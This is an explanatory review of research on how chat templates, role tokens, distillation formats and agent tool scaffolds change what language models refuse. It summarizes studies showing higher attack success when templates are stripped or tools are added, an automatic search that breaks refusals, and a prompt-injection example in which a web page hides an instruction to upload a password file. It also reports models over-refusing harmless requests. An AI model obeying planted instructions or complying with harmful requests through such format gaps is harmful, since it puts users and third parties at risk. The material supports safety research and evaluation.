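# How Message Formats, Role Tokens and Agent Scaffolds Change What Language Models Refuse

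## How a scaffold turns a request into the text a model sees

A large language model refuses when it declines a request that its developer considers harmful. Developers teach refusal after the main training, largely with example requests, and each example has markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the answer should start. In use, the same model often runs inside a scaffold, which is software, together with its prompts, that adds its own instructions, gives the model tools such as a web browser and calls it many times in a row. A scaffold is also called a "harness" or "agent framework", and a model running in one is called an agent. The usual baseline for comparison is a direct call, in which a person or a test program queries the same model without a scaffold. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are identical in both settings, but the scaffold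 changes the text the model receives, which may change what it refuses.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models work the same way. A program that calls the model keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with some content and a role, the label that says whose text it is. The chat template is the fixed pattern that turns this list into one string. It uses role tokens, special entries in the model's vocabulary that don't represent words, to mark where each role's text begins or ends.

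Templates differ even between models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template puts a marker before and after the user's message, while Zephyr's starts every message with a token that identifies the speaker. Hugging Face warns that both models would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

### Two messages in two templates

A harmless conversation might contain two messages. The developer's system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions, is "You are a helpful assistant." The user asks, "What's the temperature in London?"

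Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* gives the template for a family of open-weight models from 2026. The first turn consists of an opening token, the word "system", the instruction and a closing token. The question follows in the same format, with the word "user" instead of "system". The text ends with a token that opens a third turn and the word "model". Programmers call this unfinished ending the generation prompt. It makes an answer the natural continuation; without it, a model may continue writing the user's message.

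OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use a format named harmony, which turns the same two messages into three. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the prompt opens with a system message that identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives its knowledge cutoff and the current date, sets a level of reasoning effort and lists the valid "channels". Channels label the model's own messages as analysis (its reasoning), commentary (calls to functions) or final (what the user should see). Neither the developer nor the user in the example wrote this system message. The developer's sentence moves to a separate developer role, which, according to OpenAI's guide to harmony, holds what people usually call a system prompt.

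| | Gemma 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages before the answer | two | three |
| Text that the template adds | the names of the roles | role names, identity, dates, reasoning level, channels |
| Role of the developer's instruction | system | developer, under a heading "Instructions" |
| Boundary markers | one token at each end of a turn | tokens for the start of a message, the start of its content and its end |
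| Reasoning | on if the system turn holds a special token | a line in the system message sets the level |
| Start of the answer | after the word "model" | after the word "assistant"; the model then names a channel |

Other templates add text too. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 has a default system prompt and its successor, Qwen-3, has none. A test "without a system prompt" can therefore mean different things for different models. Qwen-3's template also adds an empty reasoning block at the start of the answer if the caller switches reasoning off.

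### The same question from a scaffold

Now let an agent scaffold send the question about London. It has a system prompt of its own and a tool schema, which is the description of a function the model may call, with its name and arguments. The model has already called this function once and the result was 15 degrees and sunny. The scaffold also has a rule about the form in which the model must write its calls. The user's words are the same as before, but the string around them differs from the direct call in these ways:

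- The standing instructions come from the scaffold, and are often much longer than one sentence.
- The schema stands ahead of the question.
- Commands about output format appear, which have nothing to do with the weather.
- The model's own earlier call follows the question.
- After the call comes the tool's output, text from outside the conversation.
- The question is no longer the last thing before the answer.
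- Reasoning from earlier steps may still be in the string.

Where each addition goes depends on the model. The table includes a third model, DeepSeek-V4, also from 2026, whose format DeepSeek describes in an encoding guide.

| | gpt-oss | Gemma 4 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool schema | developer message | system turn, between two special tokens | system or user prompt, in a block on how to write calls |
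| Rule about format | a line in the system message: function calls go to the commentary channel | none in Google's example; special tokens mark a call | the same block, partly in capitals |
| Tool result | a message whose role is the function's name | inside the model's own turn | inside a user message, between tags |
| Does reasoning from before the latest user message stay in? | no | no | only if the prompt has tools |

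The last row matters for experiments because adding one schema to a DeepSeek-V4 conversation of several turns also adds the block of format commands and brings back all the old reasoning. A comparison "with and without tools" on this model would therefore change three things at once, unless the tester kept to a single turn. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the old reasoning is kept to maintain a continuous chain of thought over long agent tasks, which is sensible engineering. Stripping old reasoning can also remove instructions, because in the encoder documented in vLLM's *deepseek v4 encoding* (vLLM is a program for serving open models), that step deletes any developer message before the latest user message.

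Scaffolds sometimes get the template wrong. *Fix tool result format*, a correction to the code of one agent program, describes one such error with a Qwen model. Qwen's template puts tool results inside a user turn, between tags. The program had put them in a separate turn labelled "tool", a label that never appeared in the model's training. The model ignored the results and kept repeating the same call. Official material is not always consistent either. When a user pointed out that the published gpt-oss template and the harmony guide ended earlier answers with different tokens, an OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong. DeepSeek released V4 without a template in the usual file format, providing only Python scripts that build the string. Some apparent effects of scaffolds on behaviour could come from such errors.

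### What the roles are meant to carry

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that a role identifies the speaker and also determines how the model should read the text and what it should write after it. A user label marks text from outside that may be hostile and needs a reply. An assistant label marks the model's own output, which the model should trust and continue. Reasoning models have another role for their chain of thought, whose conclusions they should act on.

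Roles also carry authority. OpenAI ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool, and the model should follow the higher role when instructions conflict. The model has to learn this ranking, because no program enforces it when the model writes its answer. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of conflicting messages to follow the system message over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. The training only partly worked. In one test, the system message forbids a certain phrase unless a secret condition holds, and the user tries to get the model to produce it anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

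The tool role came in with agents. An agent reads web pages, emails and files written by people other than its developer and user, and this text has to enter the same stream as everything else. If it were labeled as user text, a sentence in a web page would have the same authority as a user's request. When text has a tool label, the model should use it as information and never follow it as instructions, although Ye and colleagues found that models often go by how a text sounds rather than by its label.

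As the table shows, a web page that an agent fetches goes into the lowest-ranked role in gpt-oss, a user message in DeepSeek-V4, and the model's own turn in Gemma 4. In the last two, inner markers still give the model a way to distinguish the page from other text in the same role. But according to Ye and colleagues' account, the outer label marks the page as text to answer in DeepSeek-V4 and as text to trust in Gemma 4.

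### How refusal gets into the model

Developers train refusal late in training, by showing the model good answers to harmful requests, by rewarding such answers, or both. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it replies. Whatever the method, the model learns from strings, not abstract requests. Hugging Face advises developers to run their training conversations through the chat template first, so that the tokens in training match those in use. OpenAI used its harmony format throughout gpt-oss's training, and warns on the harmony software's page that the models will not work correctly in any other format.

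Every refusal a model learned in training followed certain tokens, often with no tool schema or page of agent instructions in the context. The model may have learned to refuse harmful requests whatever their format, or its refusals may depend partly on how closely a request resembles those in training. Testing it only in the training format can't distinguish these possibilities, so the experiments vary the format.

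### Three things that change, and two ways to fail

A scaffold changes the input, as the London example shows, and also which outputs count. In a direct call, any text counts as an answer, including an apology. A scaffold parses the model's text and turns some of it into actions, such as running code, sending a message or clicking a button. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) stresses how much this differs from a questionnaire, where a model picks one of a few options and nothing happens. It calls the assumption that questionnaire answers predict agent behaviour "scaffold-generalization". If a scaffold accepts only well-formed tool calls, it is unclear how a model would express a refusal.

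Finally, a scaffold changes the number of model calls. In the cycle Google describes, the model writes a request for a tool and stops. The application runs the tool and appends the result, and the model reads the longer string and continues. One lookup therefore takes two model calls, and four lookups in sequence take five. The model might decline at any of these calls. A scaffold can change any of these three things without changing the others. For example, a new template with the same messages changes only the input, while a loop around an unchanged prompt adds calls.

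Agents can fail at safety in two ways. One is to comply with a harmful request from the user, such as writing threatening letters to a neighbour and posting them, when the agent should refuse. The other is to obey instructions that a third party has planted in material the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to upload a file of passwords. The user's request is harmless, so the agent should write the summary and ignore the hidden instruction rather than refuse. Training against one failure need not help with the other, since a model that refuses harmful requests from users may still obey instructions hidden in web pages.

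### The measures

Studies often report three rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful attempts that end in the harmful output or action, so lower is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR) can change by different amounts, as an example with invented figures shows. A tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests directly to a model. It refuses 90 of the harmful requests, gives a harmful answer to seven and a useless answer to three. It also refuses four harmless requests. The refusal rate on harmful requests is therefore 90%, the ASR 7% and the over-refusal rate 4%. When the tester runs the same requests in a scaffold, the model refuses 70 harmful requests, carries out 18 and tries but fails to carry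 out 12. It also refuses two harmless requests. The refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, but the ASR has risen by only 11, because an agent that tries to do harm can still get a tool call wrong. With a less capable agent, both rates might fall. The over-refusal rate has dropped to 2%, which suggests that the model has become more willing in general, not just worse at spotting harm.

For prompt injection, the tester counts how often the agent obeys a planted instruction. If 100 web pages each contain one and the agent obeys 12 of those instructions, the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%, regardless of the refusal rate.

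Published figures do not always fit these definitions. For example, OpenAI reports the share of answers that a grading model did not find unsafe. On non-violent illicit requests in the harder of two test sets, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.692, so the grader judged about 31 of every 100 answers unsafe. Readers cannot tell from the score how many of the other 69 were refusals.

Some studies examine a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to identify what the model represents, such as the role of a piece of text. A refusal direction is a direction in activation space that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

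## Experiments that change only the chat template

The most direct way to test whether refusal depends on format is to send a model the same harmful request several times, changing only the markers around it. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They mainly study distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. But they also tested the students before any distillation, and those results show the effect of the template alone.

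### Five versions of one request

The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B, all safety-trained. The requests covered 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark, with five requests per behaviour. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage.

| What the model received | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
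| Full chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| Template without the tokens that begin and end the text or a turn | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| Template without the tags for user and assistant | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Non-chat format: plain headings "Instruction" and "Response" | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Raw query, with nothing around it | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

All three models were safest with the full template, but removing parts of it affected them differently. Llama's attack success rate (ASR) rose with each row of the table and nearly tripled, while Gemma's stayed within a range of about six points. Qwen's ASR was highest when only the role tags were missing and fell when the rest of the template was also removed.

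Only Llama's column rises from top to bottom, as every column would if refusal weakened whenever the input moved further from the training format. Refusal also doesn't seem to depend on a single token, or at least not on the same one in each model. Explaining why template tokens might matter at all would require measurements inside the model. For Qwen, a damaged template weakened refusal more than having no template, so a scaffold that gets one label wrong may do more harm than such a small error suggests. Because the models differ in these ways, a result from one is a poor guide to another.

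With 1,600 requests, chance alone could shift a rate by two to four points, depending on how similar the five requests for each behaviour are. The order of Gemma's rates may therefore be noise, but Qwen's 31-point rise is far too large to be due to chance.

The five versions differ in their text as well as their special tokens. The full templates for Llama and Qwen add a system message to the raw query. Gemma's does not, which may partly explain why Gemma changed least. The non-chat format adds a sentence saying that an instruction follows and that the model should write a response.

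Removing a template can also stop a model from producing coherent text. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, sent 640 prompts to Gemma 4 31B with and without its template. With the template, almost every reply made sense. Without it, about three quarters were degenerate, mostly endless repetition. Two automated judges found more harm without the template and a third found less, but most of the replies that each judge flagged in that condition were degenerate. Gu and colleagues concluded that the test could not measure the template's effect on harm. Counting refusal phrases was no more reliable. It showed an effect of 52.5 points because repetitive text doesn't contain the apologies that mark a refusal.

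Budathoki and colleagues don't report how many replies were incoherent for their five formats. If the HarmBench classifier scored incoherent replies as harmless, they could partly explain Gemma's fairly low ASR on raw queries, and the true order of the formats might be different. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples of incoherent replies making safety judgments unreliable after fine-tuning.

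A public service wouldn't use most of these formats on purpose, and its users can't remove the template it puts around their messages. The models here are also small, and they received single text messages without tool schemas or earlier turns. So the table shows that refusal can depend on the template, but not how much it does in a large model inside a working scaffold.

Callers make one template change in everyday use when they switch Qwen3's reasoning on or off, which removes or adds the empty reasoning block. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared the two settings at four model sizes, using the same weights for both settings at each size. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest, which has eight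 billion parameters, though the increase in the largest model was not statistically significant. It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from the format, because the model writes out its reasoning before answering only when reasoning is on.

Developers can also use the template to make a model more careful. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested a template and a system prompt together, both designed for safety. Refusals of malicious prompts rose by 12.5% on average, and the models refused no harmless prompts. Because this result is for the combination, the template's own effect is unclear.

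### Distillation with and without the chat template

For each position in an answer, a teacher model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary training shows a student only the token that the written answer contains. Distillation also trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information. Budathoki and colleagues combined the two, so that training reduces

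L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD

The first term grows when the student gives a low probability to the token in the written answer, and the second grows when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. Here α is 0.5, so the two terms have equal weight.

The training data were about 11,400 harmless instructions with answers from Dolly, a public dataset. In each model family, one student was trained on this data in the chat template and another in the non-chat format. The next table gives the ASR of both students and the untouched model when tested in each format. It also includes results on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories.

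| Model | Distilled in | HarmBench, chat | HarmBench, non-chat | SORRY-Bench, chat | SORRY-Bench, non-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | (untouched) | 12.2 | 35.4 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| | non-chat | 29.8 | 33.3 | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| | chat | 39.8 | 42.6 | 30.9 | 54.4 |
| Gemma | (untouched) | 11.6 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 19.9 |
| | non-chat | 14.3 | 34.8 | 19.2 | 41.0 |
| | chat | 19.6 | 27.6 | 51.4 | 71.5 |
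| Qwen | (untouched) | 17.7 | 33.9 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| | non-chat | 17.8 | 38.4 | 34.9 | 57.7 |
| | chat | 30.8 | 38.6 | 41.0 | 54.1 |

When prompted with the chat template, as these models normally are, the student distilled with the template was always less safe than the one distilled without it. The gap was widest for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, at 51.4% against 19.2%. Budathoki and colleagues therefore suggest distilling without the template and deploying with it.

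The non-chat results weaken the case for this advice. In that format, the students distilled without the template lost much of their advantage, and they were clearly less safe than those distilled with it in two cases, Gemma on HarmBench and Qwen on SORRY-Bench. On SORRY-Bench, their ASR rose 13 to 21 points above the untouched model's in the non-chat format but barely moved in the chat template. Much of the damage from training without the template therefore seems to appear outside the chat format, where a standard test would miss it.

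The students' usefulness follows a similar pattern. Budathoki and colleagues measured usefulness by how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. Gemma's score rose from 22.4 to 30.2 after distillation in the chat template, but only to 23.6 after distillation without it. A simple reading is that training changes a model mostly in the format used for training, for better and worse, and that the safer student was safer partly because it had changed less. Budathoki and colleagues reject a version of this explanation because the Llama student distilled without the template was less useful than one fine-tuned in the chat template, yet had a higher HarmBench ASR (29.8% against 22.5%). But 29.8% looks like an outlier, since the same model had an ASR of about 12.5% with two other ways of measuring the distance between student and teacher.

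Budathoki and colleagues also gave the student and the teacher different templates. When only one of them used the chat template, the ASR of Llama and Gemma stayed within about two and a half points of the untouched models'. ASR rose most when both used it, although Llama's HarmBench ASR also rose by 17.6 points when neither did, to 29.8%, which looks like an outlier. These figures fit better with an interaction between the two templates than with the researchers' view that the student's template is the main driver. They base that view on the fact that changing the student's template alone did slightly more damage than changing the teacher's alone. It is not obvious why the templates would interact, because half of the training signal is ordinary learning from written answers, and that kind of learning in the chat template, without a teacher, was enough to raise Gemma's ASR to 53.2% on SORRY-Bench.

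Mixing the formats did not avoid the trade-off between usefulness and safety. When half of the examples used the chat template, Gemma got nearly all of the gain in usefulness, but its SORRY-Bench ASR was already 38.9%.

Harmless examples may weaken refusal partly because their content is new to the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that training a model on human-written answers to Dolly questions did far more harm than training it on its own answers to them. But new content can't explain the gap between the two templates, because both students were trained on the same content.

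The gap does not seem to depend on distillation or on very small models. In ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, Gemma 2 9B went from 12.1% to 46.4% on SORRY-Bench with the chat template, but only to 12.6% without it. Gemma 2 2B was an exception on HarmBench, where the fine-tuned model was safer with the chat template (13.3%) than without it (20.4%).

### Adding and removing the refusal direction

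Budathoki and colleagues then looked for the change in the models' activations. They defined a model's refusal direction as the difference between its average activations on harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and on harmless prompts from Dolly. They compared each student's direction with the untouched model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama when the students were distilled in the chat template, and at least 0.97 for all three when they were distilled without it.

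In the students distilled in the chat template, harmful and harmless prompts also moved closer together along the direction. The distance fell by about half in Gemma, from 369 to 176, but hardly changed in Llama (20.4 to 18.5).

This evidence has two weaknesses. All of the measurements used the chat template, so a student trained in another format would look unchanged even if the damage appeared outside that template. The harmless prompts also came from the dataset the students had trained on, which could shift their activations for reasons unrelated to refusal.

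A stronger test is to change the direction and see whether the behaviour changes too. Budathoki and colleagues did this on 40 harmful prompts per model. They removed the direction from the students distilled in the chat template and added the untouched model's direction to the others.

| ASR before and after | Direction removed (chat students) | Direction added (non-chat students) |
|---|---|---|
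| Llama | 35% → 20% | 15% → 5% |
| Gemma | 25% → 62.5% | 7.5% → 0% |
| Qwen | 20% → 55% | 12.5% → 0% |

The results for Gemma and Qwen are consistent with the direction controlling refusal. Llama's fall from 35% to 20% is misleading because nine of its 40 replies were repetitive or off-topic, up from one, and the judge scored such replies as non-compliant. The additions were tested on very few prompts (Gemma's drop is three replies). None of those prompts were harmless, so it is unclear whether the models had started to refuse everything.

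The tests did not put the original direction back into the students distilled in the chat template. If doing so restored their refusals, the turned direction would be a good explanation for the damage. The tests show only that the direction affects refusal in these students.

### Fine-tune without the safety prompt, deploy with it

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model in one template and deploying it in another. They asked how a company could fine-tune a chat model for a harmless purpose, such as school mathematics, without losing its refusals. They found that using the same template for training and deployment, as most people would, was often the worst choice for preserving refusals.

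"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning: The Crucial Role of Prompt Templates" includes one of the cleanest comparisons of markers alone. Before any fine-tuning, it tested Llama 2 7B Chat with the same instructions wrapped around each request, with and without the model's special user markers. On DirectHarm4, the paper's own set of 400 blunt harmful requests, the attack success rate was 4.8% with the markers and 16.3% without. On AdvBench, an older benchmark, both rates were below 0.2%, so a tester who used only AdvBench would have seen no effect.

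They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems, with or without a safety prompt, which is a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful but safe. These are the ASRs on DirectHarm4, in per cent:

| Fine-tuning | Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no safety prompt | 2.8 | 27.3 |
| none | safety prompt | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| no safety prompt | no safety prompt | 11.0 | 22.8 |
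| safety prompt | safety prompt | 18.1 | 27.0 |
| safety prompt | no safety prompt | 6.8 | 36.3 |
| no safety prompt | safety prompt | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The last row is the pairing Lyu and colleagues recommend, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". It made Llama only slightly less useful. The model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems this way, compared with 33.5% when both fine-tuning and testing used the safety prompt. Using the safety prompt in both stages left Llama less safe than never using it, presumably because the model had learned to associate that prompt with the start of a mathematics exercise. Using a different safety prompt at test time did not fix this.

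Adding examples of refusals to the training data also helped, but mainly against requests that resembled the examples. Lyu and colleagues wrote 100 harmful requests that begin like mathematics problems. With the safety prompt in both stages and refusals in the training data, Llama still complied with 12% of them. The pairing reduced this to 4%.

The pairing protects a model only while someone controls the template, and Lyu and colleagues assume that the model's owner does. But anyone who can download the weights can send requests in a minimal text format without the user markers, and the Llama model in the last row complied with 34% of the DirectHarm4 requests sent that way. Lyu and colleagues also say they don't know why the pairing works.

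A later test on agents was less encouraging. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on harmless web browsing or coding tasks. After training on the browsing data, Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the harmful tasks in a new web benchmark and completed 76% of them. The study's own method, which supplies the first words of the agent's reply, raised the same model's refusal rate to 79%. Adding a safety prompt at test time, as Lyu and colleagues advise, gave lower refusal rates. The comparison somewhat favours the study's method, because an automatic search chose its wording using 14 of the benchmark's tasks. The web agent's standing instructions also included the line "try your best not to reject user's demand", which conflicted with the safety prompt.

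*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists training without a safety prompt and deploying with one among the defences for fine-tuned models. Latif and colleagues do the reverse. They train a small reasoning model to refuse with a safety prompt and then test it without one, because people who download an open model may never add the prompt. Unsafe output fell, although the same AI judge scored both training and test. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who trained on mathematics data and wanted to keep a side effect of that training out of the deployed format, whereas Latif and colleagues want the trained refusals to carry over.

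### Which template did the model get?

These comparisons all assume that the tester knows the right template, which was often hard to find out in 2024. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found that very small template changes weakened refusal in most of the eight open models they studied. Only four of the eight had a paper describing the template used in fine-tuning, and five had a template file in their Hugging Face upload. Llama 3 and ChatGLM had both, and MPT had neither.

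Most open models now come with their template, but there are exceptions besides DeepSeek-V4. Of the 11 models that Gu and colleagues tested, only Gemma 4 31B had no real template in the file they ran. Ollama, the program that ran the model, supplied one from its own code. Two laboratories with the same weights and prompts could therefore get different ASRs because they had different versions of Ollama, and readers could not tell why from the published data. Gu and colleagues found that the two versions they had used produced the same template, but they still advise researchers to record the program and its exact version, and to treat the template as unknown when a hosting company runs the model.

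## Experiments that give the same request with and without tools

Testers can measure the effect of tools by sending the same harmful request with and without them, but scaffolds usually also add an agent-style system prompt and an instruction to act. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) added these changes one at a time to separate their effects.

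### From conversation to tool call in five conditions

The requests came from AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. Each task comes with the functions an agent would need for it. In one, the user wants the agent to book a hotel in Newcastle and tell clients where to meet for a drug handover, and the functions search for hotels, look up clients' addresses and send emails. Eight open-weight models received the requests in five conditions:

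- Conversation: the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", there are no tools, and the message ends by asking for an answer in plain prose.
- Agent prompt: the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant in a live environment and tells it to call tools rather than describe the steps. The model still has no tools.
- Tools visible, mild prompt: the model sees the schemas of seven general tools, such as email and web search, and of the functions the task needs. The system prompt no longer tells it to call them, and the message still asks for prose.
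- Tools visible, full prompt: the same, with the sentence about calling tools put back.
- Tool call: the message now asks the model to carry out the request by calling tools.

Every version of the agent prompt lets the model decide which requests to carry out, so all of them allow refusals.

In conversation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the harmful requests. With the agent prompt but no tools, it refused 96.3%. Adding the tools lowered this to 55.1%, even though the message still asked for prose. Putting back the sentence about calling tools lowered it to 39.5%, and asking for a tool call lowered it to 9.6%. Gemma-4-12B refused almost the same share in conversation, 93.5%, but still refused 78.0% when asked for a tool call, so testing the two models only in conversation would have made them look equally safe.

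| Refusal rate, % | Conversation | Agent prompt | Tools, mild prompt | Tools, full prompt | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
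| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The agent prompt alone changed refusal rates little, and its two largest effects were increases. The effect of tools is clearest when comparing "Agent prompt" with "Tools, full prompt", because only the tools differ. Refusal fell in all eight models, by 9 points in Gemma-4-12B and 57 in Llama-3.1-8B. When tools were available, the system prompt's one sentence about calling them lowered each model's refusal rate by another 2 to 16 points.

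Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the two end conditions with 250 requests to disclose someone's private information, this time with the same system prompt in both. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4%. Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 56.4% to 48.4%, and gpt-oss-20b's small drop was not statistically significant. The effect therefore also occurs outside AgentHarm, but its size depends on the model and the kind of harm.

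The refusals that remain when models have tools also seem to be weaker. For seven of the models, Rodríguez and colleagues took 8 to 12 requests that the model refused both with and without tools, and ran an automatic search for added text that would break the refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke 92% of Qwen3-8B's refusals with tools and 25% of those without. The rate was higher with tools in all seven models. However, the samples are small, and the search aimed for a tool call when the model had tools and an agreeable opening phrase when it didn't, which may not be equally hard to produce.

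The models still seem to recognize a harmful request when tools are present, since Rodríguez and colleagues could read the harm from their activations. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) traces part of the loss of safety to the format of the tool schemas. It proposes a safeguard in which the model first judges the request with the tools described in ordinary text, then acts with the original schemas. This made agents substantially safer on two benchmarks with four models and preserved their ability to do tasks.

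### Did the models refuse less, or did the scoring change?

When the model had no tools, Rodríguez and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. When it had tools, they used a program to check whether it had called one of the functions for the task. The scoring method therefore changes along with the tools, even in the comparison that changes nothing else.

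The program could err in either direction. If a model saw the tools but wrote a harmful answer in prose, the program found no function call and counted a refusal, so the true drop in refusal may be larger than the table shows. But some of the functions are harmless in themselves. A model that searches for a hotel in Newcastle might still refuse to email the clients, and the main test would miss that refusal because it stopped after one exchange.

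To check this, Rodríguez and colleagues let the models work through the tasks over several turns and counted the runs that ended in a refusal. For seven of the models, this rate was within about seven percentage points of the single-turn rate, but Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.5% of requests in one turn and ended 31.6% of the longer runs with a refusal. It was also the least capable agent, meeting every requirement of the task only 5.9% of the time when it called a harmful function. The most dramatic figure in the study, 9.6%, therefore probably overstates how often this model would do harm, although some of its late refusals may have come after harmful steps. This check is only a rough guide because it used a somewhat different set of requests and prompts.

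A model without tools may also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, it may reply that it can't send emails. Rodríguez and colleagues did not count such replies as refusals unless they also objected to the harm. Such replies made up at most 5.2% of replies to harmful requests in conversation, too few to explain the drops.

Refusals that give no reason are harder to interpret, and they made up 65% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful requests in conversation. The models also refused between 23% and 61% of harmless requests in conversation, not counting replies that only mentioned a missing tool. With the agent prompt, which promises tools that aren't there, Llama-3.1-70B refused 66% of harmless requests, mostly without giving a reason. Some refusals of harmful requests may likewise have occurred because the task was impossible without tools. Those refusals would disappear once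 the tools were supplied, even if the model were no less cautious.

This can't account for the whole drop in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 32% of harmless requests in conversation but whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 84 percentage points. It could in principle account for the whole drop in Gemma-4-12B or gpt-oss-20b. The breakdown of refusals by reason covers only the two conditions without tools. Refusal rates on harmless requests with tools would help settle whether it does.

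### Tools that only help the model see

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026). They tested 11 models that accept images as well as text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A typical request pairs a picture of someone picking a pocket with a question about how to do it. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture or run code on it. They could not carry out the theft, so a model without tools was just as able to answer, and the harmful output in both conditions was the answer itself. GPT-5.2 scored the answers in both conditions and agreed with human annotators on 97 of 100.

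Every model refused less often with tools on each of three benchmarks. The average rate of failing to refuse rose by between 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 (14.6% to 16.8%) and 12.6 points for GLM-5V-Turbo (38.7% to 51.3%). For Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from 20.8% to 25.5%. These effects are much smaller than most of those on AgentHarm, but they are harder to attribute to anything other than the tools.

The tool condition also had longer instructions, so Takehi and colleagues tested whether the wording was responsible. They gave five of the models either short or structured instructions, each with and without tools:

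| Answers that failed to refuse, % | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| Structured instructions | 22.1 | 26.3 |

Tools added about four points to the failure rate either way, and the structure of the instructions added half a point at most. The tools' output did not seem to matter much. The failure rate was 34.2% with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture unchanged and 34.0% with a real one.

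Takehi and colleagues suspect that the harmful request has less influence on the model as tool results pile up after it. Among requests the model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. This is weak evidence, because a model that complies will also tend to use more tools. A better test was to repeat the original request and picture just before the final answer. This lowered the failure rate in every model, by 7.6% on average, which suggests that the position of the request is part of the explanation.

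The effect was larger in a commercial product, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which failed to refuse 33.1% of the requests in its ordinary form and 48.2% with its built-in image tools. Takehi and colleagues couldn't control those tools, so other differences between the two versions may have contributed to the increase.

### Requests rewritten for an agent

The experiments described so far keep the core of the request the same. Other studies rewrite it for the tool condition, which is closer to how people use agents but makes it harder to identify the cause of any change in refusals.

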